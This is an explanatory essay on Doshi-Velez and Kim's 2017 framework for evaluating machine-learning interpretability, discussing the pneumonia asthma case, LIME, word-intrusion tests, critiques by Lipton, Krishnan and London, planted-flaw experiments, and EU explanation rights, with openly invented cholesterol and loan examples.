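# Evaluating interpretability: Doshi-Velez and Kim's 2017 taxonomy and how later research measures against it

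## How explanations of machine learning were judged before 2017

Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim defined interpretability in machine learning as the ability to explain or present a system in terms that a person can understand. Their paper appeared on 28 February 2017 as *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability*, and within days they changed the title to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. Doshi-Velez was a computer scientist at Harvard and Kim a researcher at Google. Both had built models for people to read. Kim's 2015 doctoral thesis at MIT was about interactive and interpretable models, and Doshi-Velez had helped design a topic model, which is a kind of text-sorting model. Their 2017 paper was instead about what evidence a researcher should show before calling a system interpretable, and it sorted the possible tests into three kinds.

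### Models that people can read, and models that need explaining

In machine learning, a model is a function that turns a description of a case into a prediction. The description consists of features, which are separate facts about the case, such as a hospital patient's age, heart rate and history of asthma. During training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the function, called parameters or weights, until the predictions fit a collection of past cases. Developers then test the model on cases they held back from training, and its accuracy is the share it gets right.

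Some trained models are short enough to read. A sparse linear model multiplies each of a few features by a weight and adds up the results. A rule list is a series of if-then statements, and a small decision tree is a flow chart of simple questions. A doctor can read a rule and agree or disagree with it. For example, *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) includes a typical rule from a program that assessed pneumonia patients: if the patient is younger than 23 and blood oxygen is above 47.5, predict low risk.

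A neural network is much harder for the doctor to interpret. It passes its inputs through layers of small units, each of which computes a weighted sum and applies a nonlinear function to the result. A single weight usually means nothing on its own. Researchers call such a model a black box because people can see its inputs, its outputs and even all its weights without learning why a particular patient got a particular score.

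One response is a post-hoc explanation, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), a widely used method of this kind. To explain the label a black box has given a document, LIME makes thousands of copies of the document with random words missing, runs the black box on each copy, and fits a sparse linear model to the outputs, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original. The words with the largest weights in the linear model are the explanation. For a photograph, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of deleting words.

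In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, π measures closeness to the case in question, L is the error g makes in imitating f nearby, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The first term stands for faithfulness, meaning how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computes. The second stands for interpretability, and in the experiments it was just a cap on the number of words or patches.

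Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of this method. If f is highly non-linear even close to the case, no linear g will approximate it well, and a model that labels sepia photographs "retro" cannot be explained by which image patches are present. Fitting g also adds some noise, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) documents sources of uncertainty in LIME's output that a user would not see.

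### What accuracy missed in the pneumonia records

The usual example of why people might want explanations even from an accurate model is a medical project from the mid-1990s, Cost-Effective HealthCare, whose researchers hoped to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. They had records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals, and used 9,847 to train models and 4,352 to test them. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight methods on these records, including logistic regression, a standard linear method for yes-or-no outcomes, and a neural network with about 600 weights. The methods' error rates were all within 1% of one another over the range the researchers examined.

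*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the network did much better than logistic regression on another of the project's datasets, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5. The team still decided not to use the network on patients.

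A rule from the rule-learning program put them off: a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but when the team asked them about the rule, they thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than the rest.

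The test score could not have exposed the problem, because the held-back patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients, and the asthmatics among them had received the same aggressive care. They too survived at a high rate, so a model scored better if it called them low-risk. The prediction would fail only when somebody acted on it by sending asthmatics home, which would remove the care that had made it true. Ambrosino and colleagues had already pointed out that their data covered only inpatients, so any model trained on it depended on the assumption that people who rarely die in hospital would not die more often outside it. The asthma rule revealed a group for whom that assumption was dangerous.

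The team could have fixed the asthma problem by removing the feature or retraining the network without asthmatics. According to Caruana and colleagues, the team rejected the network because they could not know what else needed fixing. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They used logistic regression instead. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but a person could find the weight responsible and change it.

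That caution now looks justified. Caruana and colleagues went back to the 14,199 records with a newer kind of readable model, which sums a separate risk curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, so the readable model lost no accuracy on this data. The curves also showed a lower risk of death for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason as asthma. The original team had noticed neither pattern. The claim that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern is less certain than retellings suggest, because it was inferred from the simpler models having learned it. The inference is very plausible, but the network's opacity made it hard to check.

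*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care should use the asthma pattern, because it makes the forecast more accurate. Using the same model to decide which patients to admit would be hazardous, yet its score on old records would be identical for both uses.

### Topic models and the intruding word

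So a person should look at the model, which raises the question of how to tell whether that person understands it. Researchers who study large text collections had answered a version of this question by 2009.

A topic model processes thousands of documents and produces a set of topics, each a list of words with probabilities. One topic might give high probability to "artist", "exhibition", "gallery", "museum" and "painting". Nobody specifies the topics in advance. Researchers usually scored these models by held-out likelihood, which is roughly how well a model predicts the words of documents it was not trained on. They mostly either printed some example topics to show that the topics were meaningful or simply asserted that they were.

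In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested whether topics were interpretable instead of asserting it, using a task they called word intrusion. They took the five most probable words of a topic and added an intruder, a word improbable in that topic but probable in another (so that it would not stand out just for being rare). They then shuffled the six words and asked people to pick the one that did not belong. In the set dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow, nearly everyone picks apple. If the topic's words have no clear connection, people have to guess. The score, called model precision, is the fraction of people who pick the true intruder.

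They ran the test on three kinds of topic model, each with 50, 100 and 150 topics, trained on 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. Eight workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, did each set of ten puzzles for between 7 and 15 cents. One topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had included it in the topic.

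The correlated topic model, the most elaborate of the three, generally predicted unseen text best, most clearly on Wikipedia with 100 or 150 topics, but its topics scored worst when tested with people. Across the models, better likelihood tended to go with lower precision. In a companion test, people saw the start of a document and had to spot which of four topics did not belong to it. Models with better likelihood did not tend to do better on this test either.

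Chang and colleagues raised a possible flaw in the comparison. The correlated model produces topics that resemble one another, so an intruder from a neighbouring topic may be hard to spot even when the topic is sensible. That would make the correlated model look worse than it is. Likelihood would still be a poor measure of meaning, because it does not measure whether a reader finds a list of words coherent.

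Human judgments cost money, so topic modellers soon looked for an automatic substitute and settled largely on coherence scores, which measure how often a topic's top words occur together. Early comparisons with human judgments were encouraging, but Hoyle and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, found the agreement inconsistent. Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026), in *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, gave philosophy students word-intrusion puzzles using topics from eight philosophy of science journals. The students' results and the coherence scores again did not always match, so people still have to check the scores.

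### One word for several aims

Word intrusion works because people answer a narrow question, whether the words belong together. Researchers had not agreed on such a question for interpretability in general, and Lipton (2016) argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that this was because the term stood for several ideas at once.

Lipton first identified at least five things people wanted from interpretable models: grounds for trusting a model, clues about cause and effect, assurance that a model would hold up in conditions unlike its training data (where Lipton places the asthma case), useful information for a human decision-maker, and a way to check that decisions were fair. An explanation could serve one of these aims without helping with another. For example, a diagnosis model that points to similar past patients may inform a doctor without revealing anything about how it works.

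The properties said to make models interpretable were just as varied. Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, and divided transparency into three kinds. The first, simulatability, means that a person can work through the whole model in reasonable time. The second, decomposability, means that each part of the model has a plain meaning. The third is a guarantee about the training algorithm, such as a proof that it always reaches the same solution.

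A model can be readable in its parts but too large to grasp as a whole. The pneumonia rule sets that Cooper and colleagues tested each contained between 90 and 427 rules. That is too many to hold in mind, but anyone could read a single rule and object to it, which was enough to catch the asthma problem. Lipton concluded that linear models, rule lists and trees are not inherently interpretable, because a large enough one is less transparent than a compact neural network. Even a readable weight can mislead. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features for old age or weak immunity.

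Lipton was even warier of post-hoc explanations, because developers who tune them until users are satisfied may end up with plausible but false ones. Lipton advised anyone claiming interpretability to say which sense they mean, and anyone offering a post-hoc explanation to state its objective and show evidence that the explanation meets it. Lipton did not specify what such evidence would look like.

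### "You'll know it when you see it"

Doshi-Velez and Kim took up that part of the problem a year later. Looking over how researchers backed their claims, they found two habits.

One way to judge explanations was to show that a system was useful in some application, or a simplified version of one, and conclude that it must be interpretable somehow. Doshi-Velez and Kim cited the LIME paper as an example, and its experiments show both the appeal and the limits of this approach. Ribeiro and colleagues used a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. On a new set of web pages about religion, its accuracy fell to 57.3%, while a cleaned-up version that had done worse on the newsgroup test (88.6%) reached 69.0%. Crowd workers who saw explanations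 from the two classifiers side by side were good at picking the one that would do better in the real world. They also did well with a cruder explanation method, though somewhat better with LIME.

In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten students trusted the classifier at first, and three still did after seeing the image patches LIME highlighted. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The shift is large, but the same students answered the same questions twice, so some of it may come from a second look at the pictures. The classifier also had one obvious fault, of a kind that highlighting patches of an image reveals very well. These results don't show how well LIME would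 work with a subtler fault, or with doctors instead of students.

The other habit was to declare a class of models interpretable and then compete on performance within it. Doshi-Velez and Kim listed sparse linear models, rule lists and gradient boosted trees (large collections of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before) among the classes treated this way. Caruana and colleagues, however, counted ordinary boosted trees among the unintelligible methods, even though they used boosted trees as components of their readable pneumonia model.

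Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both habits amounted to "you'll know it when you see it". They saw some value in this, because humans are the right test subjects and their judgments mostly look reasonable. But intuition is not enough when two reasonable claims compete. People cannot use it to settle whether every model in an approved class is equally interpretable, how to compare a model that uses few features with one that reasons from a few typical examples, or whether an explanation that suits one application will suit another.

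## Why explanation is needed: incomplete problem specifications

Doshi-Velez and Kim based their definition of interpretability on Merriam-Webster's entry for "interpret", adding that a human must be able to understand the explanation. Whether a system is interpretable therefore depends on who is using it, and a rule list that is clear to a lung specialist may confuse a patient. They left "explain" undefined because psychologists were only starting to work out what makes one explanation better than another. Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped experiments would supply a working definition.

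Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted interpretability mainly as a means to other goals, such as fairness, privacy, robustness and safety. Researchers have expressed some notions of fairness and privacy as formulas, and they can check a system against a formula without following its reasoning. Explanation is a fallback for goals that nobody has formalized. It lets a person read the system's reasoning and judge whether it is sound.

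### Incompleteness and uncertainty

Doshi-Velez and Kim think some systems need no explanation, for one of two reasons. The first is that mistakes do little harm, as when an ad server picks a dull advertisement. The second is that people have studied the problem well and validated the system in real use, so they trust it even though it sometimes fails. Postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, which Doshi-Velez and Kim mention among the systems that run without explanation, seem to belong under the second reason.

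Under that second exemption, enough testing can make explanation unnecessary even for a system that keeps aircraft apart, so anyone who asks for an explanation of another system has to say why testing is not enough in that case.

Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that explanation is needed because the problem's specification is often incomplete, which leaves an error that nobody has quantified. They distinguish this from uncertainty. When several sensors track a missile, the combined estimate of its position may be wrong, but engineers can calculate how wrong it is likely to be and plan for that. A small dataset also creates uncertainty, which more data reduces, but more data of the same kind does not fill a gap in the specification. In the pneumonia project, ten times as many records from the same hospitals would only have reinforced the pattern the models had learned, that asthma lowers risk.

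Incompleteness can become ordinary uncertainty as people learn more. In the asthma example, the difficult step is suspecting that asthmatics get extra treatment. Once somebody does, they can collect data on treatment and estimate its effect.

Doshi-Velez and Kim list five situations in which they expect to find such gaps:

- **Scientific understanding.** A scientist wants knowledge, and nobody can state completely what knowledge is. The best a scientist can do is ask for explanations and turn them into knowledge.
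- **Safety.** Developers of a semi-autonomous car cannot list every scenario in which it might fail, let alone run them all.
- **Ethics.** A bank may want a "fair" loan model without being able to encode fairness fully. Even if it protects certain groups explicitly, it may miss a bias that nobody considered. Word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers learned from text, turned out to contain gender stereotypes that no one had put there on purpose.
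- **Mismatched objectives.** The algorithm optimises a stand-in for the real goal. An automotive engineer might train a model to predict engine failures when the real aim is to build a better car.
- **Trade-offs between objectives.** Privacy and prediction quality can conflict. Even with both fully defined, people may not know how much of one they must give up for the other, and may have to decide case by case.

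Explanation serves different purposes in these five situations. The scientist wants the explanation itself, so testing cannot replace it. In the safety and ethics cases, explanation is a way to find faults, and other methods of finding them could be used instead. The trade-off case fits the argument least well, because an explanation of a model does not establish how much privacy a gain in accuracy is worth.

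### The cholesterol example

The paper's clearest example of a mismatched objective is a clinical system that may optimise cholesterol control without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment. The example is a single clause and includes no numbers.

Suppose drug A lowers cholesterol by 40 points in patients who take it, and drug B lowers it by 30. Half of the patients who receive a prescription for A actually take it, perhaps because it upsets their stomachs, while 90% take B. Patients who don't take their drug get no benefit. The average effects across everyone with a prescription are then

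A: 0.5 × 40 = 20 points

B: 0.9 × 30 = 27 points

A system built to choose the drug with the larger effect in people who take it will recommend A, and that choice will always be correct by the system's objective. More accurate estimates of the 40 and the 30 would not change this.

Suppose the system also gives its reasons: the patient's cholesterol level, the absence of drug interactions, and the expected drop of 40 points. A doctor who has seen patients stop taking drug A may notice that adherence is not among the reasons, and so find a gap in the specification.

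But the doctor had to supply the fact about adherence, because nothing in the explanation points to it. A reader who had never thought about adherence would probably find the reasons convincing. The doctor also can't tell from the explanation which drug is better. With B's figures fixed, A is better if more than 67.5% of patients take it, and only data on patients can show whether they do.

A clinic could also have found the problem without an explanation, by comparing average cholesterol among everyone prescribed A with the average among everyone prescribed B. But it would have to wait for the results and include the patients who stopped treatment. If its analysts dropped those patients, the comparison would leave out adherence too. If the neglected problem were muscle pain instead of adherence, no number of cholesterol readings would reveal it.

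### Explanation or more testing

The philosopher Krishnan doubts that interpretability is the right thing to ask for. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), Krishnan argues that the word lacks a precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a given technical property amounts to interpretability. Krishnan also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve them. On this view, researchers who focus on interpretability are "characterizing one possible solution as the problem itself".

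Krishnan also separates the cause of an output from its justification. In a summary of the argument, also titled *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri (2021) compares a causal account of a neural network to a person's description of their neurons firing when they are asked to justify an answer. Such a description may be true without giving any grounds for accepting the answer.

Doshi-Velez and Kim have a decent reply to the complaint about meaning. They can accept that "interpretability" is a vague word and still measure whether a certain explanation helps certain people find errors in a certain task. On the second argument, they are closer to Krishnan than the title of Krishnan's paper suggests, since they too treat interpretability as a means. They differ from Krishnan on what to do when the end is hard to define. Krishnan would have people work on non-discrimination directly, which is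 good advice if they can say what would count as discrimination in their case. A problem specification is incomplete when they can't say this, or when their definition leaves something out. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on the computations inside neural networks, quotes Krishnan's argument and asks researchers to compare their tools with other methods in every safety-relevant application.

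The ethicist Alex John London argued for testing in medicine in 2019. He observed that people expect experts to explain their advice, as a structural engineer can explain why a bridge will hold. Engineers can do this because they know almost all the relevant causes, but doctors mostly don't. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without being sure why it steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

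London concluded that regulators should treat a medical model somewhat like a drug. They should approve it for specific tasks, after trials against standard care that measure outcomes patients care about, and discourage other uses. If a less accurate model misses more disease, a blanket preference for simple models is, in London's phrase, "a lethal prejudice". London agreed with Caruana that the danger of the asthma pattern came from using the forecasts to decide whom to admit. London added that a readable model might encourage that mistake, because people who see an association are tempted to treat it as a cause.

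This is a strong argument against requiring explanations everywhere, and it fits the exemption that Doshi-Velez and Kim made for validated systems. It explains less well how people find out what to validate. A trial of the pneumonia model might well have exposed the asthma problem, but only by sending asthmatic patients home and counting the deaths, whereas doctors saw the danger by reading the rule.

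London's critics also reply that accuracy helps patients only if doctors and patients respond well to the system's output. A doctor who cannot see the grounds for a recommendation may ignore a good one or follow a bad one, so a less accurate model that people use well could do more good. The critics say the charge of lethal prejudice applies instead to those who always prefer the more accurate black box. Neither side can settle this without measuring whether doctors actually use readable models better. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, similarly holds that opacity in medicine is a problem to the extent that it undermines joint decisions by clinicians and machines, or makes it harder to ensure that a model works outside the setting it was trained in.

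A real case of discrimination gives some support to each side. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found bias against Black patients in an algorithm that American health insurers and hospitals applied to millions of people a year. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and its users treated that cost as a sign of how much care the patient needed. This is a mismatched objective of the kind Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind. The team found the bias using large, detailed datasets and did not need an explanation of the model's reasoning. *Machine learning in medicine*, which defends the pursuit of interpretability, replies that the search took great ingenuity and would have been appreciably easier if the team could have seen that reasoning. That may be true, but knowing what the algorithm predicted may have mattered more than knowing how it made the prediction.

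Incompleteness is a good reason to distrust a test score, but an explanation won't necessarily fill the gap. Doshi-Velez and Kim claimed only that explanations are one way to make the effects of such gaps visible. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, accept Krishnan's emphasis on ends and propose treating explanation methods as diagnostic tools. An X-ray helps a doctor find a fracture without giving a general understanding of the patient's health, and a heart-rate monitor has a different use. Researchers would have to show that each explanation method works for a defined use, such as finding out whether an image classifier detects one object by looking for another.

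### A test with planted flaws

Kim later took part in an experiment on almost exactly that use, reported in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). The experiment tested whether explanations can reveal a flaw that the user does not already suspect. The flaws were spurious signals, which are features that predict the label in the training data but have no real connection to the task. An example is a hospital's tag on an X-ray when the task is to estimate the age of a child's bones.

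The researchers planted the flaws themselves, so they knew the right answer. For a model that estimates bone age from hand X-rays, they started with 12,282 training images, added a tag to every image in the pre-puberty class, and trained a neural network on the result. In other versions, they used a pattern of stripes or a slight blur in the background instead of a tag. They repeated the exercise with knee X-rays and with photographs of ten dog breeds.

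To confirm that a network had learned the flaw, they took images it assigned to other classes, added the signal, and counted how often its prediction switched to the class linked with that signal. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class. (Researchers have since used planted flaws in auditing games with language models.)

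They tested three types of explanation. Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the output, and for images it produces a heat map called a saliency map. TCAV, which Kim had helped develop, measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept that the user supplies as example images. The third type ranks training images by their influence on a prediction.

The saliency maps revealed visible spurious signals when the researchers knew what to look for. On tagged hand X-rays, they compared the maps of spurious networks, which relied on the tag, with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On a similarity scale where 0.5 to 0.7 counts as moderate, three of the four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.67 and the fourth scored 0.81. For the blur, all four scored 0.21 or less. The methods also produced false positives, since maps from normal networks, which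 did not rely on the tag, still resembled the ideal tag map, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61.

The harder case was a user who has only ordinary images without the tag. Here Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps of spurious and normal networks and concluded that the maps would not reveal the flaw. The maps did differ, since three of the methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39 on the hand X-rays, which is weak similarity on the paper's scale. But maps from two normal networks trained from different random starts might differ too, and a user has only one network, with no normal one to compare it with. TCAV raised fewer false alarms, but it could detect the tag only if somebody thought to test for tags.

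In the user study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, judged dog-breed classifiers. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw either a model's predictions alone or predictions with one type of explanation (SmoothGrad, an attribution method, stood for the first type). They then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

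| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV gave the spurious model a median rating below the midpoint. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that none of the methods worked for users without a warning. That seems a little too harsh. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one, while people who saw only predictions rated the two the same. The explanations seem to have made users warier of the spurious model, but not enough to reject it. The medians are also crude. Among people with a warning, those who saw only predictions rated the spurious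 model higher than the normal one, which is hard to explain except as noise.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the more pessimistic reading. It proposes a different way to compare explanations from spurious and normal models, and finds that the explanations often contain information about a hidden flaw, though in forms that people tend not to notice. Better tools might detect this information, perhaps by using software to analyze the explanations, but the finding doesn't help a person looking at today's saliency maps.

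The experiment considerably narrows the argument from incompleteness. Post-hoc explanations are fairly good at confirming a suspicion about something visible. The doctor in the cholesterol example had such a suspicion because the doctor knew from experience something that the system's designers had left out. These explanations help least when nobody has the relevant knowledge, which is also when the gap is most dangerous. Readable models may do better, since people found the asthma rule without looking for it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) recommends using such models from the start, but Adebayo and colleagues did not test them.

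### The right to an explanation in EU law

Doshi-Velez and Kim called the need for a science of interpretability urgent partly because, they wrote, EU regulation would by 2018 require algorithms to explain decisions that "significantly affect" users. The review *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* also described part of the new law as a "right to an explanation".

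The law was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018 and is worded more cautiously. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When such decisions are allowed on the basis of a contract or consent, people can demand human review, state their view and contest the outcome. Only Recital 71 explicitly mentions an explanation of the decision, and it is part of the preamble, which has no binding force of its own. Article 15 is binding and entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but lawyers argued for years about whether that meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision.

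The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month, because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer a poor risk. The Court held that Article 15 gives people in this position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company can't satisfy it by handing over a complex formula, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell customers how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

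Doshi-Velez and Kim were broadly correct, though early, about the direction of the law. The legal right to an explanation is narrower than their sentence implied. It covers automated decisions about individuals, mainly so that the people affected can check and contest those decisions. A credit company could explain exactly how a customer's data led to a refusal even if its model optimised the wrong objective for everybody.

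Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. Someone significantly harmed by a decision based on a high-risk AI system's output can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most kinds of high-risk system, including those for hiring and credit scoring, and applies even if a human makes the final decision. It doesn't apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

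The Act originally set Article 86 to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for these systems, to as late as December 2027. The proposal would delay the sections that classify systems as high-risk and set duties for them, but not Article 86. People would then have a right to an explanation before the rules that determine which systems it covers took effect, and until then its practical force would be doubtful.

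## The three kinds of evaluation and how they were meant to support one another

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three ways for researchers to test whether a method is interpretable. In application-grounded evaluation, people, usually domain experts, use the explanation while doing the real task or a close part of it. In human-grounded evaluation, people who are often not experts do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher scores the explanation by a formal property, such as the number of features it mentions, as a proxy for its quality.

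The scheme follows a custom in the rest of machine learning. Researchers expect someone who builds a game-playing program to show that it beats a strong human player, and someone who proposes a general learning algorithm to test it on a range of standard datasets.

### Experts doing the real task

If a system is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, Doshi-Velez and Kim want doctors to test it by making diagnoses with it. The test measures whether the people using the explanation catch more errors, discover new facts or discriminate less, not whether they like the explanation. Researchers in human-computer interaction already worked this way. For example, they evaluated a system that gives homework hints by checking whether students did better on a later test.

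Experts' time is expensive, so Doshi-Velez and Kim also allowed a shorter version, in which domain experts do a simpler task or only part of the real one. More experts will agree to a shorter session.

In both versions, Doshi-Velez and Kim call for a baseline to compare the new method with, and their baseline is an explanation produced by a human. Suppose radiologists find 60% of a system's mistakes with no explanation, 66% with the software's explanation and 85% with a note from a colleague. The software's explanation is a modest improvement on no explanation, but it helps only about a quarter as much as the colleague's note (6 percentage points compared with 25). A colleague can point out what matters in a scan but usually doesn't know what the network computed, so this comparison tests how useful an explanation is, but not how faithful it is to the network's computation.

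This kind of evaluation gives the strongest evidence of the three, because the researcher directly measures what the system is for. It is also slow and expensive, and its results are hard to carry over to other applications. Kim's 2017 tutorial at ICML, a machine learning conference, called it the real evaluation but noted that it makes different pieces of work hard to compare.

### People doing a simpler task

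Human-grounded evaluation suits researchers who can't easily reach the target users, or who have a general question, such as which explanations people understand best under severe time pressure. An invented task lets researchers hold everything else constant, including the task's complexity. Lay people are also cheaper than experts and much easier to find.

But without the real task, researchers can't score an explanation by how well it helps people do that task, such as reaching the right diagnosis. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted a score that depends only on the quality of the explanation, not on whether the model's prediction was correct. It should work equally well for a rule list that people read directly and for a post-hoc explanation of a black box. They suggested three experimental designs.

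In binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the one they think is better. Counting their choices gives a quantitative version of "you'll know it when you see it". The test is easy to run, but it measures preference, and people may well prefer a false explanation if it is tidier than the true one.

In forward simulation, people get an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. The right answer is whatever the model outputs, even when the model is wrong. Kim ran a live version in a tutorial, showing the audience a decision tree and an input, such as an owl at ICML, and asking them to follow the branches and then clap, stomp or raise a hand depending on where they ended up. The trees got bigger, and with the largest one Kim also asked whether people could describe its overall logic or guess which feature mattered most. Those questions are much harder, because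 a person can follow one path through a tree correctly without understanding what the tree does in general.

In counterfactual simulation, people get an explanation, an input and an output, and must say what change to the input would produce a different output or, in a variant, whether a given change would. Someone looking at a refused loan might answer that the applicant should pay off $3,000 of debt. The researcher can check the answer by running the model on the changed application.

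Doshi-Velez and Kim classified the word intrusion test for topic models as a form of forward simulation because participants have to distinguish the model's real output from a corrupted version. This classification seems loose, since participants don't predict an output from an input.

Later researchers kept the three designs and added others. *Explainable Predictive Process Monitoring* (2022) lists them along with three other kinds of task. People rate how satisfied they are with an explanation in verification tasks, use the system for its original purpose in system usage tasks, and write their own explanations of the system's outputs in annotation tasks. System usage comes close to application-grounded evaluation if the participants are the system's real users, and annotation could supply the human-produced explanations for the baseline.

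### Scores without people

Even a simple experiment with people takes time and money and usually needs approval from an ethics board, and a machine learning researcher may not have the resources for this. Functionally-grounded evaluation needs only a computer and a formula that serves as a proxy for interpretability. The researcher then has to find the model that scores best on the formula. That can still be difficult, because quantities like the number of rules in a list change in whole steps, and standard training methods rely on smooth changes.

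Doshi-Velez and Kim gave two examples of a suitable experiment. A researcher might improve the accuracy of a type of model that people already find interpretable, or show that a new method outperforms its rivals on a property such as sparsity. Both require earlier experiments with people showing that the type of model is interpretable or that the property is a good proxy for interpretability. Without that evidence, a sparser model has not been shown to be more interpretable. In a tutorial, Kim asked whether an explanation with five units would save more patients than one with ten.

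Doshi-Velez and Kim also allowed functionally-grounded evaluation when a method is not yet mature and when experiments with people would be unethical. The ethical exception is easy to accept, since nobody should let doctors treat patients on the basis of an untested explanation as an experiment. The exception for immature methods is much looser. Every new method is immature, and they did not specify when the exception ends, so a researcher could rely on it for years.

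The condition is also harder to meet than it looks. Doshi-Velez and Kim give decision trees as an example of a possible proxy, saying that people have considered them interpretable in many situations and citing a position paper. This is close to the habit they had criticised, although they go on to treat the choice of proxies as an open problem. Validation also may not carry over from one setting to another. If students understand 5 features better than 50, doctors won't necessarily work better with 5 than with 10.

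### One loan explanation through all three tests

An invented example shows how the tests can disagree. A bank uses a neural network to approve or refuse loans, and loan officers review its refusals. The bank wants an explanation that helps the officers catch wrong ones. One candidate is short:

*Refused because debts equal 48% of income, the applicant has been in the current job for under a year, and the applicant missed one payment.*

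The other candidate is a list of twelve items that gives every debt separately.

For the functionally-grounded test, the bank sets a limit of five items. For the human-grounded test, it runs forward simulation with lay people, who see an application and an explanation (with the decision itself hidden) and predict whether the network will refuse. For the application-grounded test, its own loan officers review a batch of refusals that includes 20 the bank knows to be wrong. Some officers also get a colleague's written note on each application, as the human baseline. The made-up results are:

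| Test | No explanation | Short explanation | Long explanation | Colleague's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items (limit: 5) | – | 3 | 12 | – |
| Lay people's correct predictions of the network's decision | 55% | 85% | 62% | – |
| Wrong refusals that officers caught, out of 20 | 8 | 7 | 15 | 14 |

The short explanation easily passes the first two tests but doesn't help in the third. The long one exceeds the limit and barely helps lay people, but officers who use it catch almost twice as many wrong refusals, about as many as they catch with a colleague's note.

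Suppose that most of the wrong refusals happened because two companies had reported the same car loan, so the network counted it twice. An officer who reads that debts equal 48% of income sees a good reason to refuse, while one who reads the full list sees the same $9,000 loan on two lines. The lay people did well with the short explanation because a high debt figure strongly suggests that the network will refuse, and in forward simulation they get full credit for predicting a refusal even when it is a mistake.

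The short explanation might be better than the long one for an applicant who wants to know how to get a loan next year, once somebody has corrected the debt figure. But a bank that ran only the two cheaper tests would have given its officers the wrong explanation.

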